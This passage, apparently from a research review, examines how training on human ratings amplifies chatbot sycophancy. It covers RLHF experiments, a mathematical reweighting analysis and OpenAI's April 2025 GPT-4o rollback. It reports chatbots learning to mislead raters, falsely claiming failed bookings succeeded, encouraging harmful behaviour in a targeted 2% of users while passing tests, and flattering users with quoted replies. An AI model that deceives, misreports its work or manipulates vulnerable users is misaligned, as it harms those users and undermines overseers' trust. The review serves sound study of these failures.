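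There are other reasons for caution. The chatbots were small even for their time, and larger models may respond differently to the same training. Participants had no money at stake and no need for an 8K television. The training relied on a simulated customer and simulated outcomes, although the team checked the customer against people. Thirty people judged each of ten scenarios, and the model's choice of shop matched the majority's in all ten, though that result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions whose effects unfold in many stages.

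The most important limit for corrections is that the tasks concerned hidden facts about products, and the customers didn't start with a mistaken belief. They asked which television had 8K, and the chatbot either told them the truth or misled them. Someone who insists that a particular set has 8K, and is told it doesn't, also has to accept having been wrong. The experiments show that hindsight reveals when good news was false, and they give good reason to expect that it would also improve ratings of corrections. They don't show by how much, or whether a user who rejects a correction would ever act on it and learn that it was right.

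### Raters who cannot find the error in time

A rater with no personal stake can still approve a false answer if checking it takes longer than the time allowed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a realistic chance to check. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They had the passage, the answer a chatbot chose, and its argument for that answer. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. They could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

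Raters saw a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only problems that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

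Someone guessing between two answers would accept a wrong one about half the time. On the reading task, raters accepted wrong answers only slightly less often than that before the training and considerably more often after it. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models became barely more accurate. Raters said that invented evidence, including made-up statistics, had convinced them. The trained model also wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people thought to run.

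The conclusion the paper became known for, that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, now looks doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the ICLR machine learning conference, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages short. In roughly 86% to 88% of the reading examples, the model received too little of the passage to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it couldn't check answers against it. Training under these conditions could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

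When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, they also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of falling as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again, accuracy was near the level of guessing but still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the change of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. They reran only the reading task with the general reward model, and they didn't repeat the human ratings. They also found cuts in about a third of the programming problems.

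The human judgments remain useful even though the training was flawed. People who had the source text and a bonus for getting it right still accepted many wrong answers within three minutes. The flawed training also produced arguments that fooled them more often, but the experiment no longer supports the claim that standard training reliably has this effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the broader concern that optimizing for feedback can reward misleading people, and they treat feedback from users as a different case from that of paid annotators. Someone using a chatbot usually has less to go on than Wen's raters did. The traveler, for example, has no copy of the entry rules open and no bonus for checking them.

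### Teachers, ratings and later results

Universities have collected satisfaction ratings for much longer than AI companies, and they can compare those ratings with what students learned. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records from the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Every section of the introductory calculus course had the same syllabus and exams. Each professor graded one exam question for all the students, so a lenient professor couldn't raise the grades of their own class alone. Students then had to take mathematics, science and engineering courses that built on calculus, whether or not they had enjoyed it.

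The researchers estimated each calculus professor's effect on students' results in calculus and on the same students' results in the later courses. They then ranked the professors by each effect and by average student evaluations. The evaluations had a correlation of 0.36 with results in calculus but -0.31 with results in the later courses. The professor whose students did worst in the later courses ranked sixth in the evaluations.

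The researchers speculate that less experienced professors may have taught closely to the exam, which everyone teaching the course saw in advance, while more experienced ones taught for a deeper understanding. Students of more experienced and higher-ranking professors did tend to do worse in calculus and better afterward.

This closely parallels the timing problem, because students gave their evaluations before the later courses could show what they had learned. An objective measure can also come too early, even if it is accurate. The calculus exam was a real test, but professors whose students did well on it tended to have students who did worse later (a rank correlation of -0.68).

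The parallel has limits. The professors' effects were small: a professor one standard deviation above average raised results by only about 5% of a standard deviation in either calculus or the later courses. A correlation of -0.31 also leaves many well-liked professors whose students did well afterward. In an earlier working paper that covered more subjects, Carrell and West concluded only that evaluations were poor predictors of later achievement. Students were also judging a whole semester of teaching, not a single message telling them they were wrong. They didn't rate the same professor again after the later courses, so there is no hindsight rating to compare with the first one.

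*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the experience of a single answer. The researchers randomly divided 149 Harvard physics students into two groups, and each group took one class of each of two kinds. In one kind, students listened to a polished lecture in which the instructor solved the problems. In the other, they tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave the same solutions. The students learned more when they tried the problems first, scoring 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test, but they felt they had learned less, by 0.56 standard deviations.

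The researchers attribute this partly to fluency. Students take the ease of following a smooth explanation as a sign that they are learning, and the struggle of working on a problem as a sign that the class is going badly. In interviews, 15 of 17 students described the active classes as disjointed. Students who knew more physics beforehand judged their own learning more accurately. If the same applies to chatbots, the users who most need a correction may be the least able to see its value.

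At the end of class, Deslauriers and colleagues measured both how much students felt they had learned and how much they had actually learned, so delay doesn't explain their result. A rating can miss a benefit that already exists because the effort of getting it feels like failure. The students weren't resisting correction, since ten of the 17 worried that the instructor would not correct the mistakes they made in class.

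The result also doesn't hold everywhere. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) ran a very similar randomized experiment with 146 medical students. Active sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and the feeling of learning by 0.56, the same amount by which it had fallen at Harvard. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* does agree with the Harvard result, reporting that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little.

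The medical students had already done team-based learning in their first year. They also had only a minute or two to discuss each question before the instructor explained the answer, so they may have struggled less. Boedeker and colleagues didn't test either explanation. If the short wait made the difference, a passport warning that comes with renewal instructions and the finished itinerary should lower ratings less than simply telling the traveler they are wrong.

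## How training on ratings amplifies a preference for agreement

In the Bali example, 62 of 100 raters chose the answer that agreed about the passport. A chatbot that matched their choices would agree with such users 62% of the time. Training against a reward model can push that figure much higher or lower. Shapira and colleagues worked out when each happens by treating training as a change in the odds of answers the chatbot could already give.

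### How training reweights answers

The base policy is the chatbot before RLHF. For any prompt x, it assigns a probability to each possible response y. Most of the analysis simplifies the agreement indicator A(x, y) to 1 if the response endorses the user's stance and 0 if it corrects that stance.

RLHF then looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward - (1/β) × distance from the base policy

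The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. β is the optimization pressure. A large β makes distance cheap, so the chatbot can move further from its starting point in pursuit of reward. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the base policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this solution because the data and the model are limited.

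Suppose the base policy agrees about the passport in 40% of its answers, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.49 higher than every correcting one, as a 62 to 38 preference implies. At β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2 × 0.49), about 2.66. Agreement then has a weight of 0.4 × 2.66 = 1.07 and correction keeps its weight of 0.6, so the new rate of agreement is 1.07/1.67, or 64%. The table gives the rate at other pressures and for two variations.

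| β | Starts at 40%, reward lead 0.49 | Starts at 40%, reward lead 0.20 | Starts at 1%, reward lead 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 1% |
| 1 | 52% | 45% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 64% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 89% | 65% | 10% |

At β = 5 the chatbot agrees far more often than the raters chose agreement, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. The smaller lead of 0.20 is closer to real data. It corresponds to a 55% win rate, which is how often responses that agreed inappropriately beat responses that didn't in Chatbot Arena.

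### The covariance result

For any pressure and any mixture of rewards, the change in agreement is

change = Cov(A, exp(β × r)) / Z

The covariance is calculated over the base policy's own answers. It is positive when the answers that agree tend to have a higher exp(β × r) than the answers that correct. With a yes-or-no indicator, the formula becomes

change = p(1 - p) × (M1 - M0) / Z

where p is the base policy's rate of agreement, M1 is the average of exp(β × r) among agreeing answers, and M0 is the same average among correcting ones. In the passport example at β = 2, setting the reward for correction to 0 gives 0.24 × (2.66 - 1)/1.67 = 0.24, which is the rise from 40% to 64%.

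A chatbot that almost never agrees with an error changes little, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. The factor p(1 - p) is 0.24 when p is 40% but only about 0.01 when p is 1%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the base policy is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. This is right for gentle training, but at β = 5 agreement rises from 1% to 10%, as the last column of the table shows.

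Under weak pressure, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and the condition becomes simpler:

change ≈ β × p(1 - p) × (average reward for agreement - average reward for correction)

At β = 0.1, the increase is 0.1 × 0.24 × 0.49, or about 1.2 percentage points. Across a set of prompts with equal p, weak pressure increases agreement with false beliefs if agreement earns a higher average reward than correction.

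### Why a majority for agreement may not be enough

A reward model can score correction higher on average even if raters usually choose agreement, because a near-unanimous choice counts for much more on the reward scale than a narrow one. For example, nine corrections in ten might be curt and lose to the agreeing answer in 62 comparisons out of 100, while the tenth explains how to renew the passport, includes the finished itinerary, and beats the agreeing answer in 199 comparisons out of 200.

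Agreement then wins 56% of all comparisons. It leads the curt corrections by 0.49 but trails the excellent one by 5.29, so its average lead is 0.9 × 0.49 - 0.1 × 5.29 = -0.09. Training at β = 0.5 would cut agreement from 40% to 24%, mostly by making the excellent correction more common.

Shapira and colleagues prove the point with a different case, in which a few agreeing answers are so poor that raters almost always reject them. Those answers also lower the average reward for agreement, but they protect users less. Under stronger optimization pressure, the model stops giving the poor agreeing answers but keeps giving the persuasive ones, so it agrees more often.

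Average rewards reliably predict the effect of training only when training is weak, because a higher β gives more and more weight to the highest scores. If the excellent correction won 95 comparisons in 100 instead, agreement would average 0.15 more reward than correction, and very weak training would raise the share of agreeing answers by a fraction of a percentage point. At β = 2, that share would fall to about 2%. Similarly, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can make agreement more common under strong training even if its average reward is lower.

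These calculations also assume that the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula. If real choices don't fit it, the reward model may not match the preference it was fitted to. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which the raters' choices favor agreement by an average of 0.32, but the best-fitting reward scores favor correction by 0.07.

### A penalty on agreement

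If agreement has an unearned advantage in the reward, a developer can subtract it. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

λ = (1/β) × ln(M1/M0)

or zero if M1 is no larger than M0. In the passport example, this comes to 0.49 at every β. After the subtraction, agreeing and correcting answers have equal rewards and the chatbot agrees 40% of the time, as it did before training. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the base policy, this one is the closest to ordinary RLHF. It leaves the relative odds of any two correcting answers alone, so the chatbot can still learn to write clearer ones.

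A penalty of 0.49 doesn't reduce the 40% share of answers that were already wrong. Lowering it to 10% at β = 2 would take a penalty of about 1.39.

In practice, it is difficult to know when to apply the penalty, which is meant only for prompts where the user is wrong. Applying it everywhere would also penalize a chatbot for correctly confirming that a passport is valid. The penalty also requires a detector of agreement that can distinguish a neutral answer from a soft endorsement. A chatbot trained against a flawed detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

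Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not train a model on it. They do cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the selected answers less sycophantic. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) have since trained models with a similar penalty. They turned Claude's published constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, into 329 criteria. AI judges scored answers on the 89 criteria most relevant to the experiments, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores.

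The team estimated the weights from rankings made by AI models and found that the resulting reward encouraged sycophancy. When they penalized sycophancy instead, the trained models' answers depended substantially less on users' stated opinions, including on topics left out of training. Their detector compares an answer with new answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, so it can be used without checking whether the user is right. The experiment is good evidence that such a penalty can work in three models of 12 to 20 billion parameters. But because the preferences came from AI models, it doesn't show how large a penalty would offset the bias in real users' ratings.

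### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have this bias by adding user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts, the user asked a question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and suggested an answer, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the chatbot had already answered and the user objected. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

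The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer. Because corrections scored higher on most prompts, training on these scores would usually push a chatbot toward the facts. But 30% to 40% is a large share for questions with known answers.

The measurement is rough. The instruction to support the user may have made the responses sound more encouraging or confident, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the difference may come from style. Some prompts had no fact to correct, such as one where the user guesses that the chatbot's favorite color is blue. The list of prompt templates also includes one where the user suggests the right answer.

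The team then tested the predicted direction of change with best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N answers. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so even a tiny lead can have a large effect. If a chatbot agreed 40% of the time and every agreeing answer scored slightly above every correcting one, the best of four answers would agree 87% of the time (1 - 0.6^4).

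As predicted, selecting from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where agreement had the higher average score and less common on the other prompts. This evidence is stronger because the researchers had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model. When Anthropic tested its own reward model, larger samples barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. That result fits the same account if the scores favored neither disempowering answers nor the alternatives.

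A public chatbot was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. This comparison is less direct because the chatbot's developers apparently used a different reward model.

### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

The theory takes the raters' preferences as given, but Shapira and colleagues suggest two ways a preference for agreement might arise. Raters may favor an answer that seems supportive even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they may favor the answer that matches their own belief, which rewards agreement whenever they share the user's mistake. With self-labeling, the rater is the user, so the rater always shares a sincere mistake in the prompt.

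They therefore conjecture that self-labeling produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than independent labeling does. Suppose, for illustration, that people who share a misconception prefer the agreeing answer 80 to 20, and everyone else prefers the correction 70 to 30. If users who hold the misconception rate the answers themselves, agreement wins 80% of comparisons. If independent raters do it and 30% of them share the misconception, agreement wins 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45%. For a chatbot that starts at 40% agreement and is trained at β = 2, the users' ratings would raise agreement to 91%, and the independent ratings would lower it to 31%. But if 70% of the independent raters shared the misconception, agreement would win 65% of comparisons, so independent labeling helps least with common misconceptions.

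Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture, and no later study appears to have tested it directly. In a good test, people who sincerely hold false beliefs would write prompts and compare the answers, and other people would compare the same answers. Researchers would then train a separate chatbot on each group's ratings.

The indirect evidence is thin. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured different agreement gaps across datasets, but this can't settle the matter because the datasets also differ in subjects and instructions. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) used posts about personal conflicts and found that not only participants who sympathized with the person asking preferred receptive replies. That suggests independent labelers would still reward some of what raters reward now. However, a receptive reply need not agree with anyone, so the finding is more about manner than false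 beliefs.

### Training on simulated users

In an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took self-labeling to an extreme by training a chatbot only on the reactions of the users it was advising. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of thumbs ratings. The team trained the chatbot on these ratings with KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not a comparison between two answers, and repeated the process over several rounds.

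Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A real traveler would have discovered the failure after giving the rating. In a therapy-like setting, users who wanted to do something harmful gave better ratings to answers that encouraged them, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

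Since few real people would reward such advice, the researchers then made most of the simulated therapy users give sensible ratings. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from their background and encouraged the harmful behavior in them, while giving the other 98% appropriate answers. It still targeted the 2% when their background didn't describe them as gullible.

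The reweighting formula helps explain this result because it applies to each prompt separately. If something in a prompt shows that a user will reward agreement, training can raise agreement on that prompt without changing the others. For example, if agreement rose from 40% to 89% for 2% of users and stayed at 40% for the rest, the overall rate would rise by only about one percentage point, which a company could easily overlook. Standard sycophancy tests often detected no change in Williams's chatbots, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbots scored no differently from the original model.

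The team's two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

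All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. They call one setting unrealistic because users in it had a good experience after taking harmful advice. The experiment shows what this kind of training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues also point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the independent annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators have in common. This is a second reason to suspect self-labeling, besides the rater's mistaken belief.

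### What happens in real training pipelines

Several groups have since measured sycophancy in open models at successive stages of training. Their results support the idea that preference training can amplify agreement, but also show that it doesn't always do so and that human ratings aren't always the cause.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report the clearest rise in sycophantic agreement in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked OLMo 3 7B questions that it could answer correctly, then had a simulated user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training with DPO and 32% of the time afterward.

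In about half of the comparisons behind this rise, a large model had written the preferred response and a very small one the rejected response, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. None of the comparisons were user ratings. The larger model also gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. The preference data contained no explicit examples of giving in, and the individual responses looked neutral. But when the researchers retrained OLMo 3 on these pairs with the preferred and rejected labels swapped, it gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% with the original labels. Six other methods of preference training, including KTO, had at least as large an effect as DPO.

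A chatbot can become more agreeable because the models that wrote its preferred examples were agreeable, even if no rater rewarded agreement. User ratings could have this effect if they favor better-written answers and the models that write better are also more sycophantic.

On the same test, sycophancy fell slightly after Tülu 3's preference training. When Blank and colleagues replaced the preference data with responses from the large and very small models, sycophancy more than doubled. As the theory would predict, the choice of data determined whether sycophancy rose or fell.

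Yang and colleagues, who found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, measured a much smaller change in OLMo 3. Its score on their test of giving in to objections rose from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their simulated users escalated through four kinds of rebuttal, ending with a citation, so the model probably already gave in often before preference training, which left little room for a large rise. The biggest jump they found at any stage after imitation training, 11.7 points on agreement with users' opinions, came from OLMo 3's final stage of reinforcement learning, which bases rewards on checkable answers rather than ratings.

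Studies disagree partly because they treat two behaviors as one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated them in 13 versions of open models, from raw pretrained models to finished chatbots. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and gave more weight to a professor than to a source described as unreliable. Abandoning an answer because the user objected was largely absent in the pretrained models, but every later version did it more often than the pretrained model it came from.

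A low rate of switching can also be misleading. Yao and colleagues measured how strongly a model favored its answer before the user made a claim, and how much the claim shifted that preference. Later training tends to make models more certain of their answers, so a finished chatbot can switch less often even when the user's claim influences it just as much.

The traveler's message contains the mistaken claim from the start, so this case resembles the first behavior, which can occur without any training on ratings. In the reweighting formula, that tendency is part of the base policy, and ratings can strengthen or weaken it. It is reasonable to expect a chatbot to agree with the traveler about the passport some of the time before that training, but the 40% in the example is an invented figure.

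The largest of these studies, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), covers 741 versions of models from 30 lineages. Huang and Cai gave each model a short moral account and a verdict presented as the model's own, then had the user disagree. In most lineages, the models yielded to the user even before the later training stages. Between the pretrained and finished versions, the effect of an opposing opinion typically changed by about 11 percentage points, up in some lineages and down in others. Unlike Yao's team, Huang and Cai supplied the first answer themselves, so some models may have abandoned a verdict they had never favored. This could explain why the pretrained models yielded more readily than in Yao's study.

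The questions on which a model gave way changed more than how much it gave way overall. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, 90% of the questions singled out by the checkpoint from its own preference training were among those where the finished model yielded most. For a model built from the same pretrained base by another route, the figure was 50%. Two chatbots with the same average score can therefore have different weaknesses, and one might correct the traveler about the passport while the other does not.

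## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and ChatGPT became so flattering that users mocked it in public. Researchers can test open models before and after each stage of training. For ChatGPT, they have to rely on what OpenAI publishes and what its employees tell reporters, and both sources are unusually detailed about this update.

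### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on April 24 and completed it the next day. It expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. Users soon posted many examples of ChatGPT's replies on social media. VentureBeat (2025) describes a message from someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing that the family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user, writing in deliberately misspelled English, asked about their IQ. ChatGPT put it between 130 and 145 and added that comparing the user to most people was almost an insult.

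Both messages appear to have been tests by people who wanted to expose the problem, so the replies show that the model could respond this way, but not how often it did. The first reply still failed to correct the user, since a good answer would have questioned the belief about the radio signals and urged the user to call a doctor.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first explanation, came out on Tuesday, April 29, and acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The fuller account of its training and testing followed on May 2.

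### A second reward alongside the first

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't describe the primary signal or give the weight of either reward.

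Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. He suspects this model was too easy to over-optimize, because reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to favor whichever is easiest to increase. Meta had a similar problem when training on users' heart reactions made its chatbot say goodbye too often.

A new reward can weaken an old one even if the new one doesn't favor agreement. In an invented example, a chatbot agrees with a mistaken user 40% of the time before reinforcement learning, and the primary reward scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement. The optimization pressure is β = 5, as in the strongest case of the earlier passport example.

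| Rewards used in training | Overall lead | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | correction by 0.50 | 5% |
| Half primary, half a reward that scores both answers equally | correction by 0.25 | 16% |
| Half primary, half a reward that scores agreement 0.8 higher | agreement by 0.15 | 59% |

In the second row, the new reward has no preference for agreement, but it reduces the weight of the reward that did the correcting. In the third row, it also favors agreement. OpenAI cites both effects, saying that the changes diluted the primary signal and that user feedback, which can favor agreeable responses, probably amplified the shift.

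### How the update passed its tests

The offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. They covered math, coding, chat performance and personality, but none of OpenAI's pre-release checks specifically measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly dealt with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its overall progress.

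The lack of a test for sycophancy is surprising because OpenAI had already instructed its models, in its Model Spec, not to be sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. This New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and describes in more detail how the company chose this version.

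Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update. OpenAI chose the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, then gave those to some users in A/B tests. A version that employees came to call HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

OpenAI therefore used ratings twice, first to train the model and then to decide whether to release it. The A/B test couldn't expose flattery that the model had learned from the same kind of rating. It also added some optimization pressure, since OpenAI used it to pick the version users liked best from several candidates.

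Return rates can share the bias of immediate ratings, even though they depend on what people do after the first impression has faded. People can keep coming back to a chatbot that has misled them, and a daily return rate also rises if people come back for the praise.

The only warning came from OpenAI staff who judged the model by talking with it, without relying on user ratings. They do this before each release, in what the company calls a "vibe check", and some of them reported that this model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favorable numbers and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It has since called this the wrong decision.

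The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem informally without recording it as a test result. If the employees are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the specific fault before the release, and OpenAI gave more weight to the ratings.

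### Liked in tests, disliked in public

The update won its A/B test and then caused an outcry within two days. The complaints may have come from a vocal minority, which would partly explain the difference. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, said on Reddit after the rollback that some users had liked the update's outgoing personality, particularly for brainstorming and design (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI says that user feedback was among the signals it monitored that weekend, but it hasn't published the thumbs ratings from those days, so we don't know whether the average user's opinion fell.

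Shared screenshots may also have helped users recognize the flattery. A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant may believe it, unless they have just read a dozen posts in which ChatGPT praised ridiculous plans. This would fit the experiments in which people marked down agreement once they could recognize it as automatic, though nobody has tested it on the April update.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, said that people were discussing sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it, and that later models would flatter more skillfully. The public noticed absurd praise for absurd ideas. Both the public and the testers who felt that something was off would have been much less likely to notice a chatbot that failed to correct a mistaken belief about a passport in an otherwise sensible answer.

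### How much the thumbs ratings contributed

OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Jang also called it a mistake to overweight short-term feedback such as thumbs-ups.

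Developers usually settle such a question with an ablation, in which they repeat the training with one ingredient removed. OpenAI could train the same update without the thumbs reward and compare how often the two versions correct mistaken users. It has published no such comparison, so the case against the thumbs reward rests on the company's own judgment and on the reward being new.

It is also unclear whether the thumbs reward was new. OpenAI says in its May 2 account that the update introduced it, but three days earlier it had described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models to apply the Model Spec. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that this was apparently the first time OpenAI had used the ratings in this way, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used them less directly before, for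 instance to select training examples, but it hasn't explained the discrepancy.

GPT-4o was also sycophantic before the April update. On the Sunday of the rollback, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic. These included the late-March version, known internally as GG, which OpenAI then restored. If the thumbs reward first appeared in April, it can't explain the flattery in March.

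OpenAI showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much*, a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished in 2026. These were immediate ratings by the people who had written the prompts, so they were open to the same bias as thumbs ratings. But nobody has published the agreement gap in this data.

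The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on April 28 that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and that the company had found an "antidote". Willison (2025) suspected that the cause was an instruction to try to match the user's vibe, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. The prompt is unlikely to be the only cause, because McLaughlin expected the fix to make the model only slightly better at first, and OpenAI replaced the model anyway.

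Memory's role is less clear. OpenAI had seen cases where stored information about a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Meta's later tests with user profiles make it plausible that memory contributed, but many users who posted screenshots in April 2025 may have had little stored information relevant to their joke prompts.

On this evidence, the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made an already sycophantic model more sycophantic. It may have been the largest cause, but the published information doesn't show how much of the change it accounts for.

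### Mistake or business model

Lambert regards the update as an error in training and evaluation. He disagrees with some respected people in AI who, he says, believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and retreated only because of the reaction. He reports that the people he talked to who train chatbots' behavior at the leading companies were not concerned with user retention.

The later reporting complicates his defense. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. What Lambert heard could still be true, because the people who train a model and the people who decide whether to release it can have different goals. The reporting also doesn't show that anyone wanted flattery, since selecting versions by how much people like and use them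 can produce a flattering chatbot unintentionally.

Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that this result was inevitable for any company that shapes a chatbot's personality with A/B tests, and said that Microsoft's Copilot had the same problem. "Inevitable" is too strong, because a company can include other measures in its A/B tests, as OpenAI later did. But if A/B tests can also produce this result, removing one reward might not be enough to prevent it.

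Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy. But he asked what those tests would have shown and whether the rollback had solved the problem. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads research on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

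Their doubts about the rollback were justified. The restored March version had improved at math, science and coding, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. So ChatGPT's default was again a version that Altman had called too sycophantic. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, three of whom died. These cases show why leaving a false belief uncorrected can be far more serious than a missed flight, but some of the conversations began before the April update, and the cases don't establish what part ratings played.

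### What OpenAI changed

In its first explanation, OpenAI said it was revising how it collected and used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the second, it promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a new version first.

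The promise about blocking releases most directly addresses what went wrong in April, because it lets testers' judgment override favorable ratings. It is also hard for outsiders to check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted in July that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

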